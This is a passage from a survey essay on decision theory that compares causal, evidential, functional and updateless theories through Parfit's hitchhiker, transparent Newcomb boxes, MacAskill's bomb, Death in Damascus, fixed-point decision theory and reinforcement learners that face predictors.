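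The better argument concerns twins and other exact copies. Arbital suggests that if you have to imagine that 91 (7 times 13) is prime, you should at least imagine it as prime every time it comes up. Supposing that your procedure returns "cooperate" here and "defect" in an identical run next door is like supposing that 91 is prime only some of the time. This is persuasive when the runs are identical. But Arbital grants that the existing methods may not handle anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places, and most predictors, especially human ones, do something much less exact than running the same algorithm.

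MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by applying EDT to policies instead of acts. This needs only correlations, which one can observe, and it seems to disagree with FDT only in cases that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. An agent who adopted it would take one box on Friday without any theory of logical causation, but she would again be choosing a policy because it was good news, and Lewis's objection to that would still apply.

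## Acting after the prediction can be seen

In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends one-boxing only because the agent doesn't know what is in the opaque box until she has chosen. In some related problems, she acts after seeing what the predictor did. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about it, so EDT and CDT recommend the same option. Anyone who thinks she should still leave money behind needs a different argument.

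### Parfit's hitchhiker

A problem named after Derek Parfit concerns a traveller stranded in a desert, who will die unless a passing driver takes her to town. He will do so only if he foresees that she will pay him $100 when they arrive. She has no cash with her and would have to withdraw it in town, where he can't make her pay. They will never meet again, and nobody else will hear about it. Suppose that she cares only about her life and her money, that she values her life at $1,000,000, and that the driver's R is 0.9. Her two policies then have these values:

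EU(pay in town) = 0.9 × (1,000,000 − 100) = 899,910

EU(refuse in town) = 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000

If she is going to refuse, only a mistake by the driver can save her. Paying is the better policy as long as R is above 0.500025, so his predictions need to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At an R of 0.9, paying is better for any fee below about $888,889.

Once she is in town, however, refusing saves her $100. CDT recommends refusing because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. EDT recommends it too. In the desert, it would have been excellent news that she was going to pay, since this would have meant that a rescue was likely. In town, she already knows that he rescued her:

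P(rescued | pays & in town) = P(rescued | refuses & in town) = 1

The same thing happened to EDT in the toxin puzzle once the agent could look at her bank balance. FDT recommends paying because the traveller's decision procedure appears in both the driver's forecast and her own choice at the cash machine, and she asks what it should return in both.

The driver responds to his prediction of what the traveller will do in town, not to what she intends in the desert. In the toxin puzzle, an agent who formed the intention to drink and later dropped it would keep the million, while a traveller who sincerely intends to pay but would change her mind at the cash machine reaches town only if the driver misjudges her. Her thinking in the desert still comes early enough to affect his forecast. Neither CDT nor EDT is reflectively consistent in this case, since by the standards of both, a device that forced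 her to pay the $100 later would be worth $799,910 to her in the desert. Without one, she can foresee that she will refuse to pay, and the driver usually can too.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, thinks a causal decision theorist can accept all this without changing her advice about the act. He suggests using CDT to evaluate characters and rules as well as acts. It is then right to be the sort of person who pays, because drivers rescue such people, but the right act in town is still to refuse to pay. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" for this, since the disposition is rational and the act it leads to is irrational, but no single thing is both. MacAskill accepts that a traveller with the right character will therefore do the wrong thing in town.

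Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, would remove the conflict by changing what the agent wants. His examples are blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in has a good causal reason to refuse a blackmailer, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. Similarly, according to CDT, a traveller who would mind cheating her rescuer more than losing $100 should pay him. This may be why paying seems obviously right to many people, but it doesn't settle what a traveller without such feelings should do.

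### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose now that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box upon seeing the money there. Because it forecasts her response to one particular sight, the case makes sense even for someone who would defy any forecast she was shown. The predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent who finds the second box empty can take the $1,000 from the other, so only her response to a full box matters:

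| What she does if she sees the million | Forecast right (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

An agent who follows CDT or EDT and sees the million is choosing between a certain $1,000,000 and a certain $1,001,000, so she takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so 99 times out of 100 she finds the second box empty. Before the prediction, she would commit to taking only one box if she could.

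Schwarz objects that "faring better" is ambiguous. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among people who see an empty box. One-boxers fare better only if we also count which situation people end up in. Schwarz agrees that an engineer should count this if she wants to build an agent that does well over its whole life, but he doesn't think it follows that the agent should leave $1,000 behind when it can see the million.

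### Choosing a policy without updating

The updateless version of CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe takes one box here, even if the agent never had the chance to bind herself. It differs from ordinary CDT in two ways. When the agent can see something before she acts, ordinary CDT calculates

E[U | do(act), what she sees]

Besides replacing the act with a policy, she must stop updating on what she sees and use the probabilities she had before she looked. If she compares policies but still assumes that the million is in front of her, the policy of taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead, because she leaves out the cases in which that policy would have kept the box empty.

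MacDermott and colleagues also apply both changes to EDT and, for comparison, construct a version of FDT that updates. Under all three theories, the agent takes both boxes if she updates and one box if she doesn't. It therefore makes no difference in this problem whether she thinks of the connection between her choice and the forecast as causal, evidential or logical.

An agent who chooses in this way still uses what she learns. MacAskill suggests otherwise with an example about sandwiches. Someone used to think she preferred avocado to hummus, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He argues that choosing by her earlier probabilities would absurdly lead her to pick avocado. Abram Demski, who defends a theory close to FDT, replied that a policy can depend on what she will have learned. By her earlier probabilities, the best policy is to try both and eat whichever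 she turns out to like, so she now eats hummus. She uses her observations to determine which part of the policy applies, but not to compare policies.

An agent who chooses without updating does not take a sure gain merely because she can see it. The traveller gives up $100, and the agent with the transparent boxes gives up $1,000. Each can tell herself that she would probably not have the larger benefit if she were someone who also took the smaller one. She can't tell herself this after losing a bet on a fair coin in which a perfect predictor pays her $200 on heads, provided that she would pay $100 on tails. The policy of paying is worth $50 on average, so an agent who chooses without updating pays even after seeing tails, when she gets nothing for her $100 and would have gained only if the coin had landed heads.

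She also has to decide which earlier probabilities to use. If she first hears of the bet after the coin has landed tails, she never knew about it while giving heads a probability of one half. She can work out what she would have thought, but it is not obvious why she should pay $100 because of an opinion she never held.

In an Oxford thesis on how AI systems might make decisions, Barnett defends a version of CDT that selects policies and does not update on certain observations. Barnett admits that not updating is counterintuitive but thinks a theory needs this feature to give predictors and simulations their proper weight. It is also useful when an agent has to give others reliable assurances, as the traveller in the desert does.

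### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill describes a case in which the agent stands to lose much more. She faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Right is empty and costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would take. It put a bomb in Left if it forecast that she would take Right, and nothing there if it forecast Left. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. It also left a note saying that it had forecast Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life and knows that nobody will ever predict her again, so she has no reputation to protect.

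CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. An agent who follows FDT reasons as follows. If her procedure returned "Left" when she saw a bomb, it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, and the predictor would have put no bomb in the box. If it returned "Right", the predictor would have put a bomb there and she would have to pay. With her life valued at $1,000,000 again, the expected costs are

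cost(Left on seeing a bomb) = 10⁻²⁴ × 1,000,000 = 10⁻¹⁸

cost(Right on seeing a bomb) = (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × 100 ≈ 100

So FDT recommends Left, and would do so unless she valued her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. But this result depends on an almost infallible predictor. If it made one mistake in a thousand, Left would cost $1,000 on average and Right $99.90, so FDT would recommend Right. The average costs are equal at about one mistake in 10,000. The traveller in the desert could rely on a much less accurate predictor because being someone who pays never costs her more than $100.

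MacAskill considers this worse than any of the implausible advice that CDT or EDT gives. He thinks it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. Expected utility is a method for dealing with uncertainty, and this agent has none, since she knows that one act would burn her to death and the other would lose her $100.

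Demski replies that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a process that puts agents into it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does across everything that process might produce. In the bomb case, the process almost never puts a bomb in front of someone who would take Left. On this view, an agent who burns is like a gambler who lost a bet at excellent odds, and her loss doesn't show that the bet was foolish. The comparison is imperfect because the gambler can't get her stake back, whereas the agent can still save her life by paying $100 when she makes her choice.

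*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT on the grounds that the agent and the predictor both depend on her decision procedure, as two calculators depend on the same addition function. This is a good reason to expect the simulation and the agent to agree. But the simulation took Right, so if she now takes Left, they have disagreed. Either she will take Right after all, or the connection between them that was supposed to justify taking Left has failed in her case. A defender of FDT can answer that she should choose her policy without considering whether the connection has failed. But that answer relies on not updating, and the shared procedure does not explain why she shouldn't update.

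Critics answer that, however unlikely the situation was, it has arisen. MacAskill sees little reason to judge an agent by how well she does in possible worlds other than her own. Schwarz makes a similar point about a blackmailer who threatens to ruin someone unless she pays $1. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz replies that this is irrelevant to the victim, who can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other would accept.

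The rarity of the case is a better defence for some purposes than for others. Barnett, although sympathetic to choosing policies, observes that someone deciding which theory to program into an AI could dismiss a problem that the AI would never meet. A theory of ideal rationality has to cover such problems too, because it is supposed to give the right answer wherever the agent finds herself. FDT's defenders do give an answer to the bomb case and stand by it, but the rarity of the case doesn't make their answer more plausible.

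An agent can consistently pay the driver and refuse to take the box with the bomb. The traveller in town is alive, probably because she is someone who pays, and the agent who sees the million probably has it because she is someone who takes one box. The agent who sees the bomb has gained nothing from being someone who takes Left, a disposition that was supposed to save her $100 and will kill her if she acts on it. Gauthier's condition separates these cases by requiring that carrying out a commitment leave the agent better off than making none. Paying the driver meets this condition, but taking a box that she can see contains a bomb does not, and neither does paying $100 after the coin has landed tails. An agent who accepts the condition gives up the small average gain from these last two policies, but her way of deciding never requires her to ruin herself for the sake of something that didn't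 happen.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests treating such choices as cooperation with one's past self, and places that consideration outside decision theory. This is supposed to make the recommendations less counterintuitive without changing them in practice. It works well for the traveller, who can think of the $100 as a debt she took on in the desert. It helps less with the bomb, since it is hard to believe that anyone owes her past self her life because that self would have liked to save $100.

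### What the simulation saw

Another reply to MacAskill's essay points out that he doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw that Left was empty, she took it, as anyone would. In that case, a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made one of its extremely rare mistakes. The predictor never tested how she would respond to a bomb, so her response can't have affected the prediction, and even an agent who chooses without updating should take Right.

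The objection to FDT therefore requires a simulation that saw the bomb and the note. Neal's argument about simulations then applies, and the agent can't be sure she is the real one. If she is simulated, taking Left causes the predictor to leave the bomb out and saves the real agent $100. If she is real, taking Left kills her. Assuming she cares about the real agent's life and money either way, CDT recommends Left only if the probability that she is simulated is above 0.9999.

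That probability depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to take Right, both she and her simulation would see a bomb, so she should consider the two possibilities about equally likely and take Right. If she expects to take Left, the simulation would see a bomb but the real agent hardly ever would, so she should be almost certain that she is simulated and take Left. Either choice therefore seems rational to an agent who expects to make it. In Newcomb's problem, even a very slight suspicion of being simulated was enough to make a causal decision theorist take one box. It is not enough here, because the harm from a mistake would be far greater than anything she could save.

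### What an agent may take for granted

Critics of FDT assume that the agent can treat what she sees as settled while she deliberates. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, examines when an agent may do this if she knows what will happen after she chooses. In these cases, an oracle, perhaps a time traveller, learns about future events and tells the agent about them, so the events cause her knowledge as past events cause our memories. Gallow aims to show that such cases pose no new problem for CDT.

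In the simplest case, someone offers the agent a bet on a fair coin that costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads. The oracle tells her that it will land tails. If she uses the coin's objective chance of landing heads to work out what would happen if she bet, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50, or $25, and CDT seems to recommend it whatever the oracle says. Gallow agrees with CDT's critics that this would be terrible advice, but he blames the calculation. How the coin lands doesn't depend causally on whether she bets, so she should hold the result fixed when she imagines betting. The bet would then certainly lose her $50.

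It is harder to know what to hold fixed when the outcome does depend on the agent's choice. A pauper has to go into battle tomorrow. His chance of surviving is 90% if he spends his life savings on armour and 10% if he doesn't. The oracle tells him that he will survive. He may take that for granted, but not that he would have survived if he had chosen differently, so the prediction doesn't show that he should save his money. If he buys the armour and lives, it probably saved him, whereas if he lives without it, he was lucky and buying it would have been a waste. If he values his life ten times as much as his savings, CDT recommends buying the armour only if he already thinks it more than 20% likely that he will buy it. Gallow regards this dependence on the pauper's expectations as a flaw in CDT, but he denies that foreknowledge is to blame for it.

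Sometimes the agent must set her knowledge aside altogether. Gallow compares this with lying in bed on the morning of an important meeting. He knows that he will sleep in and therefore miss the meeting, so he tells himself that there is no reason to get up. This reasoning is bad because he would not have this knowledge if he got up. Similarly, suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells her that she will take the $1. She should take the $100. As she forms the intention to take it and sees herself carrying it out, she should become increasingly confident that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembered its prediction. If she takes the $1 instead, she did know that she would, but that doesn't make her choice inevitable or excuse it.

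Reuben Stern disagrees about a case with the same structure. Smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs, and the oracle tells the agent that her lungs will blacken. Stern says she should smoke, since her lungs will blacken anyway. Gallow adds to the case that the agent is confident that only smoking blackens lungs. If she then decides not to smoke, she gains strong evidence that the oracle was wrong, so she shouldn't rely on its prediction while deciding. Stern reaches his answer by holding foreknowledge fixed under every option. Gallow applies the same method to the agent who can have $1 or $100, but the oracle instead tells her that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If she holds that fixed, taking the $1 looks just as good as taking the $100.

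So one should ask whether the agent would still have the knowledge if she decided to act differently. The traveller would clearly still know that she is in town, because neither paying nor refusing gives her any reason to doubt it. Likewise, an agent who sees the million and takes both boxes learns that the predictor misjudged her, but she has no reason to doubt that the money is there.

The bomb case is less straightforward because the predictor is far more reliable than anyone's eyesight. Suppose the agent allows a one-in-a-billion chance that the bomb and the note are not what they seem. If she finds herself taking Left, then either the predictor has made an error that it makes once in a trillion trillion cases, or she has misperceived what is in front of her, which is a million billion times more likely. EDT would then recommend Left, as FDT does, because someone who takes Left is almost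 certainly not taking a bomb. MacAskill avoids this by stipulating that she is certain of the outcomes, and he argues that anything in a person's evidence has a probability of 1 for her. He adds that his principle could be restated for agents who are only nearly certain. But an agent may be nearly certain that there is a bomb in Left only because she expects to take Right, and she would then no longer have good reason to believe it if she decided to take Left.

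## Choices that shift when they are expected

An agent who can see what is in a box can often work out what the predictor forecast, or the predictor could tell her. Learning the forecast may change what she does, so a forecast that would have come true if she hadn't known it can turn out wrong. The same thing can happen without an announcement if the agent expects to do something and knows that the predictor will have expected it too.

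### Forecasts that the agent hears

Suppose that a friend tells Ana how likely she is to come to a party. Let p be the probability he announces, and f(p) the probability that she comes after hearing it. He is right only if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point. The number of fixed points depends on how Ana responds:

- She dislikes being predictable, so the surer he sounds, the less likely she is to come, with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. The only fixed point is 0.5. If he says 0.2, she comes with probability 0.68. If he then corrects himself and says 0.68, the probability falls to 0.392, and further corrections bring him closer and closer to 0.5.
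- She always does the opposite of what he expects. If he announces a probability above 0.5, she stays at home, and otherwise she comes. There is no fixed point, so nothing he tells her can be right.
- Three other guests also hear the forecast. Each comes with probability p, and Ana comes if at least two of them do. Then f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, and the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. If he says 0.6, the true probability is 0.648, and repeated corrections take him towards 1. If he starts at 0.4, they take him towards 0.

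If f is continuous, it must have a fixed point. Since f(p) can't be below 0 or above 1, its graph starts on or above the line y = p and ends on or below it, so it has to meet that line. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts about any finite number of options. Ana can defy every forecast only because her response jumps from one extreme to the other. If she tossed a coin whenever he said exactly 0.5, he could say 0.5 and be right.

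*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses such forecasts in a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. It compares predicting a defiant agent to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. If an agent always does the opposite of the forecast she hears, a predictor can be accurate only by keeping its forecasts from her.

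An agent who does what she is told to expect has a different problem, because the predictor can steer her by choosing among the forecasts that would come true. In the example with the other guests, a friend who wants Ana at the party can forecast 1, and a friend who wants her to stay away can forecast 0. Either forecast would be correct, and neither friend would have lied to her or threatened her.

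However, Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent chooses her pattern of responses. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, suppose that she would take only the second box if she saw the million in it, and both boxes if it was empty. A predictor that would rather keep its money can leave the second box empty and still predict her correctly. If she would take only the second box whatever she saw, leaving it empty would be a mistake, so an accurate predictor has to fill it. With this policy, she gives up $1,000 whenever the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty.

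Demski and Garrabrant also describe a card game in which the forecast is about something the agent knows. Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability q that the card is high, and Alice loses q² dollars. She loses nothing if she shows a low card. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he can tell that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she has a high card. This policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, q is always 0.5 and she loses only 25 cents. To get this result, she has to hide even a low card, though showing it would avoid any loss that time.

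### Death in Damascus

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) takes its best-known example of an unstable choice from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man also knows that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in at the stated time.

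Death tells the man when he is coming but not where. If he named the city, the man would go to the other one, so no forecast would stay correct once the man heard it. The man can still make a good guess at which city is in Death's book, because Death has probably predicted whatever the man expects to do.

Suppose that a traveller in this position values survival at 100 and the trip to Aleppo at −10:

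| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Go to Aleppo | 90 | −10 |

EDT recommends staying, because Death is equally likely to find her in either city and staying saves her the journey. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Death in Damascus*, an agent who follows a logical decision theory such as FDT would first ask how Death decides whom to speak to. Some people would die if they stayed in Damascus but would flee to safety if Death warned them. Death can't truthfully warn these people, so he can't follow a rule of warning everyone who is about to die. How someone would respond to a warning therefore affects whether she gets one.

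CDT has more trouble. Let p be the traveller's credence that she will go to Aleppo, and suppose that Death is never wrong, so that p is also her credence that he is waiting there. Then

EU(go) = 90(1 − p) − 10p = 90 − 100p

EU(stay) = 100p

If she is sure she will stay, going is worth 90 and staying nothing. If she is sure she will go, going is worth −10 and staying 100. Neither choice is ratifiable, since each looks worse than the other once she supposes she has chosen it. Khan (2023) explains in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that Gibbard and Harper thought a theory should report this instability and not try to remove it.

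### Deliberating until the expectation settles

Other causal decision theorists have tried to say where the traveller's deliberation should end. Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a gradual revision of p, which means giving the traveller option-credences. In his model, p rises while going looks better and falls while staying looks better, at a rate proportional to the difference between them:

dp/dt ∝ EU(go) − EU(stay) = 90 − 200p

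If she starts at p = 0.2, going is worth 70 and staying is worth 20, so she leans towards going. But the more she leans that way, the more likely Death is to be waiting in Aleppo. At p = 0.7, going is worth 20 and staying is worth 70, so she leans back. She settles at p = 0.45, where each option is worth 45. She is slightly more likely to stay because the trip has a cost.

A small chance that Death errs makes little difference. If his R is 0.99, the balance is at about 0.449. Khan uses the same R and the same payoffs divided by ten but gives 0.474, which doesn't follow from those payoffs. One gets 0.474 by leaving out the cost of the trip when the traveller dies in Aleppo.

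Joyce defends this kind of deliberation by arguing that people should choose only after considering all the relevant information they have. The traveller's own leanings are information about where Death is, so if she rushed off to Aleppo at p = 0.2, she would be ignoring some of her evidence. Brad Armendt is less demanding and allows her to stop earlier if more thought wouldn't be worthwhile.

At 0.45 she has a stable opinion about what she will do, but this doesn't settle where she should go, and she has to be in one of the two cities tomorrow. In Skyrms's model she can only go or stay, so she ends up undecided. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce treat the equilibrium as a mixed act, going with probability 0.45. She can choose this act, according to Joyce, if she has a suitable chance device, such as a wheel that sends her to Aleppo 45% of the time.

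The wheel only postpones the difficulty. If it stops at Aleppo, staying looks better as soon as she believes that she is going there, so she needs a reason to follow the wheel's result. The agent in the toxin puzzle likewise needed a reason to drink after she had been paid. Joyce can answer that either act is permissible at the equilibrium, and that a rational agent may choose something she knows she will regret. On this view, the theory only has to show that going and staying are equally good. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects instead that the version that Arntzenius and David Wallace have defended depends, in many such cases, on calculating expected utilities incorrectly. He tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

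Schwarz wants decision theory to be an instruction for building an ideal agent, and such an instruction should cover cases where no option is ratifiable. He imagines that Death predicts people correctly only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister kills anyone who ends up unsure about what to do. With the payoffs above, an agent who firmly decides to stay has a 40% chance of surviving. If she deliberates her way to an equilibrium, the sister kills her. She should clearly pick a city, although neither choice is ratifiable. A defender of Skyrms could say that the sister punishes people for how they deliberate, like the predictors that Yudkowsky excludes as unfair. That reply may excuse the agent for dying, but it doesn't establish what she should do.

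### Certain death at a value of 45

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the equilibrium itself. In their version, the trip costs a thousandth of what survival is worth, and the causal agent ends up 50.05% confident of being in Damascus and 49.95% confident of being in Aleppo. They sum up his attitude as preferring to "take my chances with certain death". He never believes he can escape Death, yet when he evaluates staying, he treats Death's location as independent of his own, so he counts on a roughly even chance of survival.

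A causal decision theorist can reply that expected values are only for ranking acts and that the traveller can't affect where Death is. But the mismatch can leave her worse off when she has a further option. Suppose she can choose her city by tossing a fair coin, and Death can't foresee how it will land. She would then survive half the time and make the trip half the time, which is worth 50 − 5, or 45. An agent who follows EDT expects certain death without the coin, so she would give up almost 45 to use it. At the equilibrium, however, a causal agent already values both going and staying at 45, so she would give up nothing for the coin.

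She would have thought differently before Death wrote in his book. If she can foresee that she will choose without the coin, she expects to die, and to make the trip with probability 0.45, which has a value of −4.5. By her own causal standards, a device that forces her to obey the coin is then worth up to 49.5 to her, because it would make her impossible to predict. CDT therefore lacks reflective consistency here, as it does in Newcomb's problem. But here she benefits from being harder to predict, whereas a future one-boxer wants the predictor to foresee her choice.

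### The same method in Newcomb's problem

Evidential decision theorists can also describe deliberation as a gradual process. In Newcomb's problem, let a be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full if she takes one box, and b her probability that it is full if she takes both. Then

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000(a − b) − 1,000

One-boxing looks better as long as the gap between a and b is more than 0.001. Eells thought that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires would see no gap. Skyrms asked whether deliberation would close the gap for her. He assumed that it shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

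Let x be her credence that she will take both boxes, and suppose the gap is 3.2x(1 − x). When x is 0.5, the gap is 0.8 and she leans strongly towards taking one box. As x falls, the gap shrinks, reaching 0.001 when x is about 0.0003. The two options then look equally good to her, so she stops, almost certain to take one box. She becomes certain of taking both only if x starts above about 0.9997. Skyrms concluded that this kind of self-knowledge doesn't make EDT agree with CDT.

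Huttegger (2023) argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Skyrms stops the process too early. When the two options look equally good, the agent still regards her choice as evidence about whether the box is full, so she may have more to learn by examining her own attitudes. Huttegger therefore lets the gap between her probabilities of a full box given each choice close as she reflects, whichever way she is leaning. She may move towards one-boxing at first, but once the gap is below 0.001 she moves towards two-boxing, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

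Huttegger limits this result to agents who act "with integrity", meaning that their choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they endorse. An agent may reasonably believe that the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover by reflection. Then the gap may remain, and EDT may still recommend taking one box.

Ahmed's example of two people who share a way of deliberating poses the same problem for Eells's argument. Huttegger has shown how an evidential agent can reason her way to two-boxing, but only if she thinks she knows herself about as well as the predictor does.

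Khan applies Huttegger's method to Death in Damascus and finds that it gives no firm answer. Let a and b now be the traveller's probabilities that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and if she goes. EDT values staying at 100a and going at 90 − 100b, so she is indifferent when a + b = 0.9. If reflection brings a and b together, she stays if they meet above 0.45 and goes if they meet below it. If they start at 0.01 and 0.99 and approach each other at the same speed, they meet at 0.5 and she stays. She would then be certain of staying but still think there is an even chance that Death is in Aleppo, which is hard to reconcile with his record of predicting correctly.

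In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 wherever a and b meet. Khan proves that a similar test works for all problems with two acts and two states that have the basic structure of Newcomb's problem or Death in Damascus, so one can tell in advance whether how the gap between a and b closes will affect the choice. In Death in Damascus it does, and Khan concludes that bringing EDT into line with CDT there would require more questionable assumptions.

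### Choosing among beliefs that make themselves true

Skyrms's agent adjusts her expectations until they stop changing. If they could settle at several points, the one she reaches depends on the expectations she started with. Demski has described a theory, FixDT (fixed-point decision theory), that lets the agent choose among these points. The name and much of the idea come from Garrabrant.

In most decision theories, an agent uses her probabilities to choose an act. An agent who follows FixDT starts with a function like f, which represents her view of how the world would respond to each set of probabilities she might hold. She rules out the probabilities that would be wrong if she adopted them. From the fixed points that remain, she adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

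Suppose a placebo will cure a patient if she believes it will, even though she knows it is a placebo. Whichever she believes, that it will work or that it won't, would turn out correct, so she may as well believe it will work. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of self-confidence. Someone who thinks she can improve will work at it and become more competent, while someone who thinks she can't will not try.

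Acts can be self-fulfilling beliefs too. A robot might have a motor that turns on whenever the robot's credence that it will turn on is above 3/4, so the robot doesn't need to choose an act as a separate step. This resembles Velleman's and Joyce's accounts of decision, but FixDT adds a rule for choosing which self-fulfilling belief to adopt. Under this rule, Carlo, who gets whatever he expects from Santa, should expect the best present his mother would buy. Fernandes would say that he has no grounds for expecting it, but under FixDT, the belief only has to be accurate once he holds it.

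In Death in Damascus, suppose that the traveller goes to Aleppo with whatever probability p she believes she will. Every p is then a fixed point. If Death foresees the act itself, she dies anyway and should stay at home. But if he can read only p, and independently goes to Aleppo with that probability, she survives with probability 2p(1 − p). The value of believing p is

200p(1 − p) − 10p

which is highest at p = 0.475. At that point it is 45.125, compared with 45 at the causal equilibrium of 0.45. FixDT does slightly better because it counts the effect of p on where Death goes, while CDT holds his location fixed when it compares the two acts.

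Even if an inaccurate belief would have better effects, the usual view is that she should stick to accurate ones, because she can't adopt a belief for its effects without expecting those effects. If she expects them, her real opinion already differs from the one she was trying to adopt.

The theory also requires that fixed points exist. Demski proposes that the agent's view of how the world responds to her should be continuous, which guarantees at least one. He defends this as a limit on how precisely an agent can know herself. If an agent's credence actually makes the opposite happen, her view of the world will then be only approximately right.

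Learning causes more serious trouble, as Demski himself argues. Suppose that Ana's chance of going to parties is 3p² − 2p³, where p is now her own credence that she will go, and that she would enjoy going. Under FixDT, she should believe that she will go. But suppose she starts with the mistaken theory that the chance is always p/2. The only fixed point of that theory is 0, so she believes that she won't go, and she doesn't. Both theories predict this, so the result gives her no reason to change her mind. She could discover her mistake only by adopting a belief that, as far as she can tell, would be false.

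Even without such a theory, some fixed points are hard to learn. A belief close to 1 leads to a probability even closer to 1, so experience moves her towards 1. A belief of 0.51 leads to a probability of about 0.515, so experience moves her away from 0.5. This is harmless if 0.5 isn't worth reaching, but sometimes experience moves people away from the best fixed point.

Demski imagines a news network whose reports about failing banks can cause bank runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the number of runs keeps rising. The managers could tell the reporters to reduce every forecast by 10%, but the forecasts would no longer be accurate, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back. Demski finds such methods unsatisfying and doubts that FixDT can be a complete decision theory as it stands.

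### Learning agents that face predictors

Computer scientists have studied a simpler learner that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each act brings. It usually takes the act with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. This method, called value-based reinforcement learning, works well when the reward depends only on the act and the state of the environment.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues examine learning when the reward depends on both the learner's act and its policy, here the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. They give the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. If other drivers don't know which it has chosen, it may learn that careful driving is better. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they are always careful,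 drivers may start cutting in front of them. Careful driving then makes journeys slower and less safe than the car's trials suggested.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the learner's policy. If the learner takes one box with probability q, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability q. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5, so the average rewards are

one box: 10q

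both boxes: 10q + 5

Whatever q is, the learner gets 5 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. Its estimates come to reflect this, so it takes both more and more often, and q falls. It ends up averaging 5, although it would get 10 if it always took one box.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy settles down, it must be ratifiable in every situation the learner keeps returning to. They assume that the learner becomes ever more likely to take an act with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates would become accurate if its policy settled down. If the policy were not ratifiable in one of these situations, the learner would be taking an act that was worse than another, given its own policy. Its estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would change its policy.

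The result doesn't mean that ratifiable policies are good, as two-boxing in Newcomb's problem shows. In the version of Death in Damascus where Death can read only p, a learner with the traveller's payoffs could settle only at p = 0.45, slightly below the best policy, p = 0.475. A learner that stops experimenting could keep taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but only because it would no longer find out what it gets by taking both.

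Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's, to prove that at least one ratifiable policy exists if the rewards vary continuously with the policy. But the learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, when the trip costs nothing, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the act it ranks highest, except for occasional experiments, can't hold to an even mixture, so its policy never converges.

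Other learners choose an act more often the higher their estimate of its value, and become more decisive over time. In simulations of an asymmetric Death in Damascus, these learners usually settled on the ratifiable mixture, as long as they became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-act problem in which such a learner almost surely never settles. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is an even mixture, and whenever the learner's policy gets near it, the rewards lead the learner away from it.

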